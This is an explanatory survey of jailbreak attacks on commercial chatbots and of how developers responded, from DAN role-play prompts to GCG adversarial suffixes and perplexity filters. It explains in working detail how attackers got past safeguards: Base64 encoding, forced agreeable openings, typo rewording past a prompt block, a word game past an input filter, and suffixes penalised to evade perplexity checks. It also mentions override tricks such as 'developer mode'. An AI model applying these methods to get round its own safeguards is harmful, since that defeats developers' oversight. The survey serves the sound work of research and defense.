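# Attacks on deployed chatbots found by outside researchers, and how developers responded

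## What outsiders can attack in a deployed chatbot, and how to tell a fix from a patch

A jailbreak is an input that makes a chatbot produce output its developer built safeguards to prevent. People have been writing jailbreaks for commercial chatbots since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. University researchers, hobbyists, security firms and government testers all look for them, and many report their findings to the developer before publishing. The developer may then block the exact prompt in the report, retrain the model, put a new filter around it, or withdraw the feature that the attack needed. These changes can look identical to outsiders for a while, because the published prompt stops working in every case.

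### The parts of a deployed chatbot

A deployed chatbot combines a language model with several other systems. The model gets most of its knowledge, including harmful knowledge, from initial training on a huge body of text. Refusal training then teaches it to decline harmful requests. A system prompt, placed before the user's message, gives the model standing instructions from the developer or from a business that has built a product on the model. Safety classifiers are separate models that check the input, the output or both, and block what they classify as harmful. The developer also monitors accounts over time and can restrict those that look abusive.

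OpenAI described its own version of the stack in *Path to Astra* (2026), two days before it released its GPT-6 Astra model. This version has refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and offline detection of abuse. Accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk also get a model that refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests.

Jailbreak test results depend on which layers of a chatbot are tested. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and credited new training of the model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with the model, states that the company's jailbreak tests go to the main model without the safeguards used in production. An outsider who works through the product faces the model and those safeguards together. A developer's figure and an outsider's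 figure for nominally the same model can therefore differ widely even when both are correct.

Layered safeguards give less protection when the layers fail on the same inputs, as they often do. If a model and a classifier each stop 90% of attacks when tested alone, only 1% should get through both, provided they fail independently. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested a six-layer stack and found that attacks succeeded 57.3% of the time, compared with the 47.3% predicted from the layers' separate results. Extra layers can also refuse more harmless prompts. A seven-layer version refused 83% of those in the test, compared with a predicted 60%. Tightening a single filter has the same drawback, and OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work.

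### What an outsider can reach

Many chatbots accept images and audio as well as text, which gives outsiders more ways to attack them. A harmful request drawn as a picture may get past a filter built for text, or reach the model in a form that its refusal training covered less well.

Attackers can manipulate more through the API, the interface through which other programs call the model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of flagship models by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists the parts of the input that an attacker can manipulate. The attacker can write the system prompt and invent an earlier conversation in which the model appears to have complied already. The attacker can also manipulate the definitions and results of software tools, and models sometimes give these more authority than the user's own words. Attackers can also change settings such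 as temperature, which controls how random each reply is.

Some developers also sell access to a fine-tuning API, which lets customers train a model further on their own data. An outsider who attacks through this API changes the model instead of sending it prompts.

Nearly all of this is black-box access, meaning the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. Fine-tuning is an odd case because the customer alters the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, without seeing them. White-box access means having the weights and the gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the model's output. Anyone has white-box access to a model whose weights are public. Developers of closed flagship models keep their weights secret, but an attacker can still develop an attack on an open model and try it on a closed one. An attack that works on both is said to transfer.

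A single harmful answer may be of little use to someone attempting a long project. Testers therefore pay most attention to universal jailbreaks, reusable techniques that work on most harmful requests in a domain. They define the term differently, though. Timm and colleagues require success on at least 75% of 72 test requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Xander Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK's AI Security Institute, instead describes a jailbreak that lets a user carry out a harmful process requiring many exchanges with the model. Counts of universal jailbreaks from different groups therefore aren't directly comparable.

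### How to read an attack success rate

Most papers report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. A judge, which may be a person, a list of keywords or another language model, classifies each answer as harmful or not. The rate depends as much on the judge and how many tries the attacker gets as on the chatbot.

The same chatbot can produce very different attack success rates, depending on how a tester judges replies and how many times they try each request. In an invented example, a tester has 100 harmful requests, and on each try the chatbot has a 10% chance of giving a real answer, a 10% chance of rambling without refusing or helping, and an 80% chance of refusing. With one try per request, a careful judge would report a success rate of about 10%, while a crude judge that counts every reply without a refusal phrase as a success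 would report about 20%. If the tester instead tries each request ten times and counts it as broken if any try succeeds, the careful judge's figure rises to about 65%, because the chance that ten independent tries all fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The crude judge's figure rises to about 89%.

The chance of at least one success in K tries, each with chance p, is 1 − (1 − p)^K, provided the tries are independent and p stays the same. If the chatbot instead always answered ten of the 100 requests and never answered the other ninety, the single-try rate would still be 10%, but further tries would add nothing. Real models fall between these two cases, so nobody can calculate a ten-try rate from a one-try rate alone.

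*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an attack's measured success can depend on the judge and on the number of tries and search paths allowed. The researchers ran eight attacks on three small open models. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic scored 96.0% with a keyword judge, but 2.7% with a language model that checked whether the reply was specific and convincing. When the researchers read 50 of the final replies from one model, they found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. Changing how many tries and search paths two other attacks received turned one attack's lead of 32 percentage points into a deficit of 50. Swings this large are hard to dismiss, but the exact figures deserve little weight because the study covers 50 requests and the researchers did not validate their stricter judge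 independently. The figures also provide no estimate for a commercial chatbot.

Some published comparisons contain the same mistake. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a well-known result in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%. The higher-scoring attack was allowed 392 sampled replies per request, while the other was allowed only one. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success. The researchers also sent harmful requests with no jailbreak to Llama 2, an open model from Meta, 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success.

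Some of the test questions were also flawed. One published set of "harmful" requests included a question about tips for using adult dating apps, even though answering it isn't a safety failure.

The most awkward problem in telling whether a developer fixed something is that a judge can make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which two systems both give harmful answers half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%, because the judge raises more false alarms on one system and misses more harmful answers on the other. They also give a real example, Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model that had a safe way of responding that judges often mistook for a harmful one. A new model that merely declines in a different style could therefore look safer, or less safe, than the one it replaced.

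Success rates are still useful if they are reported with the judge and the number of attempts. Timm and colleagues checked their automated judge against 600 replies that people had labelled by hand. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones, so their counts of successful attacks are probably too low. OpenAI reports some of Astra's results by number of attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Davies measures how long his team needs to break a model. One model took about 10 minutes, with a public attack the team already knew, and a model released six months later took more than seven hours. Time is a rough metric, as he says, but it reflects effort in a way that a percentage alone does not.

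### Exploits, vulnerabilities and four kinds of response

Computer security has long distinguished an exploit, the input that works, from a vulnerability, the weakness that lets it work. Milad Nasr and colleagues apply this distinction to chatbots in *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the post announcing that a word-repetition attack made ChatGPT print passages of its training data. They illustrate it with a website that pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command. A firewall can drop every request that contains the words for deleting a table, but the website still pastes in whatever visitors type, so an attacker can find other words.

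Similarly, a filter against repeated words would stop the ChatGPT exploit, but the model would still have memorized a good deal of its training data. It could also still be made to depart from its chat training, perhaps by inputs that look nothing like the original. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version, presents two attacks that undo a model's alignment and recover memorized text.

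Developers respond to reported attacks in several ways. A *prompt block* stops the published prompt or string but leaves close variants working. A *class-level defense* stops a whole family of attacks, including variants nobody has published yet. An *interface change* removes or restricts the product feature the attack depends on. For instance, if an attack needs a forged conversation history, the developer can stop accepting histories that users write themselves. This can work even when nobody understands the weakness in the model, but honest users lose the feature too.

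The fourth kind is a *standing practice*, a test or reporting program that the developer keeps running after the finding that prompted it. OpenAI describes two in its account of Astra's safeguards. It reruns the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to make sure they remain covered, and it keeps a round-the-clock program for responding to new ones. Passing a rerun of old jailbreaks is only modest evidence of a fix on its own, since a developer could pass by blocking a large number of specific prompts.

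The best way to tell a block on specific prompts from a defense against a whole class of attacks is to try variants. Timm and colleagues expected word-for-word copies of public jailbreaks to do poorly, because providers patch the exact versions that circulate widely, so they rebuilt the mechanisms in new wording and combined them into 1,500 variants. None worked as a universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which is decent evidence that both models' defenses are broader than a blocklist. But the variants were fixed scripts, and the test left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies. Davies said in his earlier talk that his team had broken every model it had tried.

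Later models offer a second kind of evidence, which should be checked separately for each domain. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, both from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, the number of universal jailbreaks that an expert could assemble for biological threats fell from ten to none. Timm and colleagues found as many as before or more in the other four domains, so someone who tested only biology would have reported a fix. Davies found a similar difference within a single model, which took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful topics.

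Developers can run the variant test themselves by keeping some attackers out of training. For each of its fixed jailbreak tests, OpenAI generated half the prompts with an attacker model it had not used to produce Astra's training data. High refusal rates on those prompts suggest that Astra learned more than a list of known attacks, although readers have to rely on OpenAI's account of how different the attackers were.

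The remaining source is documents, such as usage policies, API references and system cards. A developer may change one of these, and the change is often the only trace of an interface change or a standing practice. Documents can also overstate what the product does, so they are most useful when someone has tested the product as well.

### Why a later improvement does not show who caused it

Suppose a researcher reports an attack in March and the developer's June model resists it. The report may have led to the fix, but the developer's own testers may have found the same weakness in January, or general safety training may have covered it without targeting that attack. OpenAI credits Astra's robustness to new training techniques and to internal and external testing, without saying how much each contributed. Nobody can tell from Astra's refusal rate which outside paper, if any, helped.

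Greater capability alone seems unlikely to explain why models have become better at resisting jailbreaks. Davies compared capability with robustness across the models in a public attack competition and found only a mild upward trend, nothing like the jump from 10 minutes to seven hours. He attributes the large gains to companies' deliberate investment in classifiers and extra training. The question is then why a company invested, and outside reports are one of several possible reasons.

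Better evidence connects a specific finding to a specific change. The strongest is a written acknowledgment in which the developer names the report and describes the resulting change. A citation in a system card is nearly as strong if the card ties the cited work to a new test or safeguard, but much weaker if the work only appears in the references. A bounty payment shows that the developer accepted the report as valid, but not whether the repair went beyond the one exploit. A dated change helps most when it is narrow and follows the report quickly. Coordinated disclosure, in which researchers tell the developer first and publish after an agreed time, helps by putting the date of the report on record.

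Statements by the researchers who found the attacks are also some evidence. Davies says his team found and reported attacks on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and on Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, then worked with both companies to fix them. Matching statements from the companies would strengthen that evidence.

Often the developer publishes no such explanation. The change log of Astra's system card has six dated entries for September 2026. They correct or add evaluation results, reword explanations and append material on other products, and none credits an outside jailbreak report. This is only weak evidence that no report led to a fix, since a developer has good reasons not to publicize a vulnerability it has just closed. In such cases, outsiders can claim only that the attack stopped working after the report, for reasons the developer has not given.

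## Role-play prompts and the first round of patches, late 2022 to mid-2023

The first widely shared jailbreaks for ChatGPT were short pieces of fiction. A user described a character with no rules, asked the chatbot to play that character, and then asked the character a forbidden question. The best known was "Do Anything Now", or DAN, which a college student wrote in late 2022 and posted on Reddit as u/walkerspider. He told Business Insider that he got the idea from a ChatGPT forum where other users were already making "evil" versions of the chatbot.

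### DAN and its revisions

Reddit users rewrote DAN whenever it stopped working. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* dates DAN 3.0 to January 9, 2023, and puts an OpenAI crackdown around the same time. DAN 5.0 appeared on February 4 and added a threat that the character would cease to exist if it ran out of tokens. The character started with 35 tokens and lost four for every refusal.

Two more versions, DAN 6.0 and a shorter one called SAM, appeared on February 7, according to Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies*. By then OpenAI seemed to have added filters. Vice's reporters could still get ChatGPT to play DAN, but in that role it refused to give its worst word or a government secret.

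Users had to guess what OpenAI had changed, since the company declined to comment to Vice. Dirks (2023) reported in *See How Reddit Users Have Unlocked the Dark Side of ChatGPT* that CNBC got DAN 5.0 to write a violent haiku, but that the prompt worked only sporadically. Users could therefore mistake a single chance refusal for a patch.

By spring 2023, Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student, was running Jailbreak Chat, a website where visitors posted jailbreak prompts and voted on how well they worked. Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*, found OpenAI fairly relaxed about jailbreaking. A spokesperson said the company learned from people who tested its models' limits, though it could suspend or ban users who kept breaking its policies. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that the company was considering a bounty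 program.

### Measuring 1,405 jailbreak prompts

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured how well the prompts worked and how long they lasted, which anecdotes like these can't show. They gathered 15,140 prompts from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets, all posted between December 2022 and December 2023. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly from users' tags, and checked a sample by hand.

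The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts. Most shared a jailbreak only once, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. Some Discord users asked others not to repost prompts publicly, so that developers wouldn't notice them. One group of prompts took 109 days to spread from Discord to the websites.

The researchers then grouped prompts with similar wording and found 11 large families. The DAN family was the earliest, and its last new prompt dates from October 2023. A later family added more tricks, such as telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions or claiming that a "developer mode" was on. Its prompts averaged 934 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), compared with 426 for the DAN family.

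To test the prompts, the researchers had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each of 13 uses that OpenAI's policy prohibited, and reviewed the questions themselves. They took five prompts from each large family, 55 in all, and asked every question five times with each prompt, for a total of 107,250 samples per model. ChatGLM, an open model, classified each reply by whether it answered the question, and its labels matched human labels about 90% of the time.

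The average attack success rate was 68.5% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the best prompt came close to 100% on each. These averages are hard to interpret because GPT-3.5 answered 41.0% of the questions without a jailbreak, and GPT-4 answered 44.2%. The prohibited uses included political lobbying and tailored legal and financial advice, which both models usually gave when asked directly. On lobbying, the jailbreaks reduced the share of questions GPT-3.5 answered from 96.7% to 89.6%.

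The questions about illegal activity are a better test, because the models usually refused them when asked directly. GPT-3.5 answered 5.3% of them without a jailbreak, 51.7% with an average jailbreak and 100% with the most effective one. GPT-4's figures were 1.3%, 54.4% and 100%.

Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both models, and the earliest of the five had been online for over 240 days, though it may not have worked for all of that time. Shen and colleagues also ran the same prompts on dated versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which gives better evidence of how long such prompts kept working. The average success rate was 68.5% on the March 1, 2023 version and 67.1% on the June 13 version. The March version came about three weeks after Vice reported new filters, so whatever OpenAI had changed in ChatGPT in February had not made the underlying model resistant to this kind of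 prompt.

In the version of November 6, the average fell to 10.3%, and the figure for the best prompt from the large families fell from 99.7% to 47.7%. The model still answered direct questions about as often as before, which suggests that OpenAI had targeted the jailbreak prompts rather than the model's general willingness to answer. The model refused even when the researchers put a harmless sum, one plus one, inside the blocked prompts. They inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that detected the prompts themselves.

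Small changes to the wording got past the November change. When the researchers put random typos into 5% of the words, the average success rate rose from 10.3% to 38.8%, and the best prompt's rate rose from 47.7% to 77.8%. Translating the prompts into Chinese and back also raised success rates. These attacks usually needed several rewordings per prompt, so some of the gain comes from extra tries, but making fewer than ten tries is easy for an attacker. Three prompts from smaller families still worked more than 80% of the time without any rewording. The November change therefore looks like a prompt block, though a broad one.

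The study may not have prompted the change. The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI and several other organisations, but when they submitted the paper, only LMSYS, which developed the open model Vicuna, had acknowledged the report.

### Two explanations for why the prompts worked

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed in *Jailbroken* that jailbreaks exploit two weaknesses in how developers train chatbots. They called the first *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes the first two goals conflict with the third.

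Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot never to reveal the ending of a mystery novel. When a user asks for the ending directly, the chatbot apologizes and declines. The user then asks it to begin its reply with a cheerful sentence agreeing to tell. That request is harmless, and training discourages the model from refusing harmless instructions, so it may comply. A refusal is then an unlikely continuation, because people who write such a sentence rarely follow it with an apology. If the model writes the opening 60% of the time and then reveals the ending 98% of the time (both numbers are invented), the user learns the ending in about 59% of attempts.

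Wei and colleagues tested whether the opening itself mattered. With an agreeable opening, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of their test requests, compared with 6% when a plain greeting took its place. DAN likewise combines detailed instructions for playing the character with a label that must come before each answer.

The second weakness is *mismatched generalization*, which means that a model has abilities its safety training doesn't cover. A model learns from a vast range of text, including text in odd formats, while its safety training covers a much narrower range. For example, Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols, turns "cat" into "Y2F0". If the user encodes the question about the novel this way, a capable model can still read it, but may answer because the examples that taught it to keep the ending secret were probably all in ordinary sentences.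 Translating requests into languages that safety training barely covers exploits the same gap.

### Tests on GPT-4 and Claude

Wei and colleagues tried these ideas on GPT-4, the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Their main test used 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing, and they labelled every reply by hand. They counted a reply as a success if it was harmful and on topic, but did not check its accuracy. The table gives the share of requests on which selected attacks succeeded. AIM and Evil Confidant are role-play prompts from Jailbreak Chat.

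| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Evil Confidant | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| AIM | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Base64 | 3% | 34% | 38% |
| Base64 combined with several other tricks | 3% | 94% | 81% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first set had only 32 requests, so each one changed the success rate by about three percentage points. But the strongest combination did about as well on a second set of 317 requests, succeeding on 93% of them with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude.

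Wei and colleagues found signs that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. Of the four role-play prompts they took from Jailbreak Chat, three never worked on Claude and the fourth worked on 9% of requests. Two of the four also stopped Claude from answering a harmless question about a unicorn, much as GPT-3.5 later refused to add one and one. The Base64 combinations, however, still worked on Claude for most requests.

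The researchers told both companies about their results before publishing, and both companies acknowledged the work. The researchers also withheld the exact text of their strongest attacks.

### Would larger models solve the problem?

Wei and colleagues argued that scaling alone, meaning larger models and more data, would remove neither weakness. For competing objectives, they pointed to the formula used to train InstructGPT, the OpenAI model on which they say GPT-4 is based. In simplified form, training maximizes

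reward − β × (drift from the earlier model) + γ × (skill at predicting ordinary text),

where β and γ set how much the last two terms count. Both of those terms pull the model back towards its behaviour before safety training, and they do so whatever its size. Mismatched generalization could even get worse with scale, because each new ability is something else for safety training to cover.

The table fits this argument. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't follow Base64 instructions, so the encoded attacks failed on it. GPT-4 could follow them, which made it vulnerable. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale, because GPT-4 had also received more safety training. That may be why role-play worked less well on it.

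Later models mostly support the claim that scale alone isn't enough. Davies found that more capable models were only mildly harder to break. But Wei and colleagues' further conclusion, that more data and scale could not fix the problem, now looks too pessimistic as a practical forecast. In 2023, combining a few known tricks broke GPT-4 on more than 90% of requests. By 2026, FAR.AI's testers could no longer get a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by combining known tricks.

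The underlying weaknesses may remain, however. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that attacks a model resists individually can still succeed in combination, because the combination falls outside what safety training covered. This is the same problem of mismatched generalization seen three years earlier.

The two explanations remain unproven. Wei and colleagues couldn't inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models, so they could confirm the explanations only indirectly. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called them a "prominent hypothesis" and described the reasons for these failures as poorly understood.

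### What people believed in mid-2023

Press coverage in mid-2023 mostly described jailbreaking as a contest of cleverness between users and developers. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, told Metz to expect "sort of a race", in which updates would stop some jailbreaks and users would find new ones. The New York Times (2023) wrote in July that people had been getting past OpenAI's guardrails for months with "clever prompts". This was a fair description of DAN and similar prompts, which people wrote by hand and anyone could read. It also made patching one prompt at a time seem workable, since each replacement took someone an evening of trial and error.

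Some people already doubted that this would be enough. According to BetaNews, OpenAI conceded in its GPT-4 paper that jailbreaks still worked and recommended other safeguards alongside changes to the model. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, told Vice that safety measures added after training were "inherently limited".

Researchers were also learning how to automate the writing of jailbreaks. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) studied how 92 people wrote them, then used the findings to build a prototype that generated them automatically. A group from Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety had already gone further in July 2023, showing that a program could search for jailbreaks without a human author.

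## Optimized adversarial suffixes, from July 2023

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a program called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. It leaves the user's harmful request unchanged and searches for an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens to add after it. The resulting suffix is mostly gibberish with a few readable fragments. The search needs gradients, so it has to run on open models, but the same strings often also worked on closed chatbots.

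According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, the researchers were attacking Meta's open chatbot when one of them, Zifan Wang, decided to try the attack on ChatGPT. They were surprised that it worked.

### How the search works

GCG searches for a suffix to make the model begin with an agreeable opening, such as "Sure, here is", and a restatement of the request, rather than give any particular harmful answer. Wei and colleagues had used the same trick by hand. The restatement matters because a search for "Sure" alone might find a suffix that changes the subject, such as an instruction to forget the request and tell a joke.

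The program scores each suffix with a loss, a number that falls as the opening becomes more likely:

loss = −log p(opening | request + suffix)

The probability of the whole opening is the product of each token's probability p, given the tokens before it. The loss is therefore the sum of −log p over those tokens. A loss of zero would mean the model would always begin its reply with the opening.

Finding a suffix with a low loss is hard because tokens are discrete, so the program can't adjust the text a little at a time. Earlier researchers had tried to optimize the continuous numbers into which a model converts each token, but the best numbers rarely correspond to real tokens, so they can't be typed into ChatGPT. GCG instead uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token swap in the suffix would change the loss. These estimates are unreliable because replacing a whole token is a big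 change, so the program uses them only to choose a shortlist. It then runs the model on swaps from the shortlist and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

In an example with invented tokens and numbers, an attack on the chatbot trained never to reveal the ending of a novel might start with the two-token suffix "blip blip". The gradients suggest two replacements for each position, and the program tries all four.

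| Suffix tried | Probability of the agreeable opening | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| blip blip (start) | 0.005 | 5.30 |
| mora blip | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| zek blip | 0.004 | 5.52 |
| blip tund | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| blip mora | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The program keeps "blip tund". The exact check was useful because the gradients had also favoured "zek", which raised the loss. In the next round, the program computes new gradients from "blip tund" and might find that "mora tund" raises the probability to 0.30 and cuts the loss to 1.20. It continues until it runs out of steps.

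In the real experiments, the suffix had 20 tokens, and the gradients supplied 256 candidate replacements for each position. At each of 500 steps, the program tested 512 of these swaps, chosen at random, and kept the best, for a total of 256,000 tested swaps. An older method, AutoPrompt, was nearly identical, except that it chose one position in advance at each step and tested replacements only there. Allowing swaps at any position made a surprisingly large difference, as the results below show.

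To find a single suffix that works on many requests, GCG optimizes it against the sum of their losses. It starts with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all the current ones. It can also add up losses across several open models, which is simplest when they split text into the same tokens. Co-author Zico Kolter said in a December 2023 talk, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, that the last step was to copy the suffix and paste it into ChatGPT.

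### Results on open and closed models

To test the attack, Zou and colleagues built AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful instructions. An open model without safety training wrote most of them from examples the researchers supplied. For a string, the attack succeeded only if the model reproduced it exactly. For an instruction, the model had to make a reasonable attempt to carry it out, but the answer did not have to be correct. Deciding whether an attempt was reasonable sometimes took human judgment.

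On Vicuna-7B, a small open model, GCG produced the exact string in 88% of cases, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt. On Meta's Llama 2, the figures were 57% and 3%. The researchers then optimized one suffix per model on 25 instructions and tried it on 100 new ones. It worked on 98% of them with Vicuna and 84% with Llama 2. Suffixes optimized for a single instruction worked less often on Llama 2, at 56%.

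To attack the closed models, the researchers optimized two suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna and a third on Vicuna and Guanaco, another open model. They joined the three to make a fourth, longer one. The table shows success rates over 388 instructions.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With a plain request to start "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
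| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 31.7% | 2.6% | 0% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 36.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% |
| Any of the four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 66.0% | 47.9% | 2.1% |

People usually quote the bottom row, which allows the attacker up to four tries. Elsewhere the paper reports 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. The results for Google's PaLM 2 are not quite comparable with the others, because the researchers sampled eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any complied. But even the single suffixes succeeded far more often than a plain request for the same opening.

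One of the researchers also reworded by hand the instructions that had failed on GPT-3.5, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and nearly all of them then worked. Running the search for longer did not always help. In one run, success on closed models rose during the first half of the search and then fell, as the suffix became too closely fitted to the models used to make it.

### Why Claude 2 did so much better

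Zou and colleagues offered two reasons for Claude 2's result. The first is that Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations, which made it a rough copy of GPT-3.5. Attacks on image classifiers transfer best between a model and its copies, so suffixes made on Vicuna should work well on OpenAI's models. This may explain why the suffixes worked most often on GPT-3.5. It does not explain why they worked on Claude 1 for nearly half of the instructions but on Claude 2 for about eight out of 388, since Vicuna copied neither model.

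Their second reason was that Claude's chat website seemed to screen each message before the model received it, while the API did not. The researchers got past this filter by first playing a word game with Claude 2, in which harmless words stood for the key terms of the request, and then adding a suffix.

The remaining explanation is whatever Anthropic changed in the model itself. That is probably a large part of the answer, although the comparison is imperfect because "Claude 1" in these tests was Claude Instant, a different product line. Kolter said in December that Anthropic seemed to have carried Claude 2's protection back to Claude 1, which had become much harder to break. Some manual work could still break it, and he took this as a reason to distrust the low score. A good enough search should do at least as well as a person, so a program that fails where people succeed is searching badly.

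Whatever protected Claude 2 was already in place when the researchers ran their tests, so it can't have been a response to the paper. The later change to Claude 1 could have been a response, but Kolter's remark is the only evidence for it, and he did not say what Anthropic had done.

### Disclosure and the companies' response

The New York Times reported that the researchers told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about their methods earlier in the week of publication, and the paper says they also told Meta. A few days was enough time to block specific strings, but hardly enough to retrain a model. The researchers published their code and some of the suffixes but withheld others. On the project's website, Zou and colleagues predicted that some of the exact strings would stop working after a while, and said it was unclear whether developers could ever fully patch the underlying behaviour.

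All three companies gave the newspaper a statement, but none named a specific change. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic said the company was researching ways to thwart such attacks and that there was "more work to be done". Hannah Wong of OpenAI thanked the researchers and said the company was always working to make its models more robust. Google's Elijah Lawal said that Bard, its chatbot at the time, already had guardrails like those proposed in the research and that Google would improve them.

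On publication day, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) reported in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that one of the published strings worked exactly as described when he tried it on ChatGPT. By December, Kolter thought the companies had done nothing except add a text-matching rule for the one string that had appeared in press coverage, probably because so many people were pasting it in.

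He then demonstrated the attack live, saying beforehand that it worked about half the time. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, had always refused to explain how to hotwire a car, but it complied on the first attempt when he added a suffix. The words he read out match a suffix printed in the paper's appendix, so at least one published string, or something very close to it, still worked after more than four months. If ChatGPT was by then using the November version of GPT-3.5, the safeguard that had stopped most of Shen and colleagues' role-play prompts did not stop this attack.

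OpenAI may have tried something broader in between. Kolter said that about two months before the talk, the attacks had stopped working on ChatGPT, which would begin an answer and then take it back. He guessed, but could not confirm, that OpenAI had added a moderation model and then removed it because it interfered with ordinary use. This is plausible and fits his broader view that developers were weighing the benefits of safeguards against their drawbacks. In his view, a filter that annoyed most users wasn't worth having when few people asked a chatbot how to hotwire a car and the answer was already on the internet.

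The companies therefore appear to have responded in 2023 by blocking specific prompts, and only patchily. Kolter knew his attack well but had no inside knowledge of the companies, so his account of their response is partly guesswork. The demonstration is firmer evidence, because a defense against the whole class of attacks would have stopped a suffix that OpenAI had been able to read since July.

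### Filters for improbable text

An obvious defense is to reject gibberish. Perplexity measures how improbable a piece of text is according to a language model. For a text of n tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × sum of log p(each token | the tokens before it)).

A perplexity of 100 means that the model gave the tokens a geometric average probability of 1 in 100. GCG's suffixes have far higher perplexity than ordinary prose, so a filter can block any text above a set threshold.

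Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested this idea within weeks in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. GCG had trouble finding suffixes that both worked and read naturally, and its success rate dropped. They then attacked their own defense by adding a perplexity penalty to the loss, assuming an attacker with white-box access. The new suffixes nearly always passed a filter that scored the whole prompt. A stricter filter scored the prompt in short windows, so that ordinary text could not offset a suffix's high perplexity, and let only 20% through.

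Other attackers used readable suffixes instead of gibberish. *AutoDAN* (2023) presents a program of the same name that builds them. It reports a perplexity of 12 for these suffixes, compared with a median of 126 for ordinary user prompts, meaning the attack text was more predictable than what real people type. A filter would have had to reject more than 90% of normal prompts to push AutoDAN's success rate below 60%.

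The threshold causes trouble for honest users even without such attacks. Google tested a perplexity filter on its Gemini models against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the filter worked extremely well on an attack that produced gibberish but poorly on one that produced readable text. Google also warned that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so a filter could flag them by mistake.

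Another defense exploits the fragility of GCG suffixes, which depend on their exact tokens. Random typos tend to ruin them, though such typos helped role-play prompts get past OpenAI's safeguard in late 2023. SmoothLLM, which adds random noise to the input, cut GCG's success rate to below 1%, according to *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of attacks and defenses. Readable attacks depend less on exact tokens, so they should survive noise better.

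Filtering a chatbot's answers looks more promising than filtering prompts, because a harmful answer is recognizable however strange the prompt was. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) tested this on 13 models, using Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3 to check the answers. GCG's success rate fell from 64.7% to 8.5%. The success rate of suffixes found by the paper's own method, which had perplexity low enough to get past an input filter, fell from 76.9% to 17.5%.

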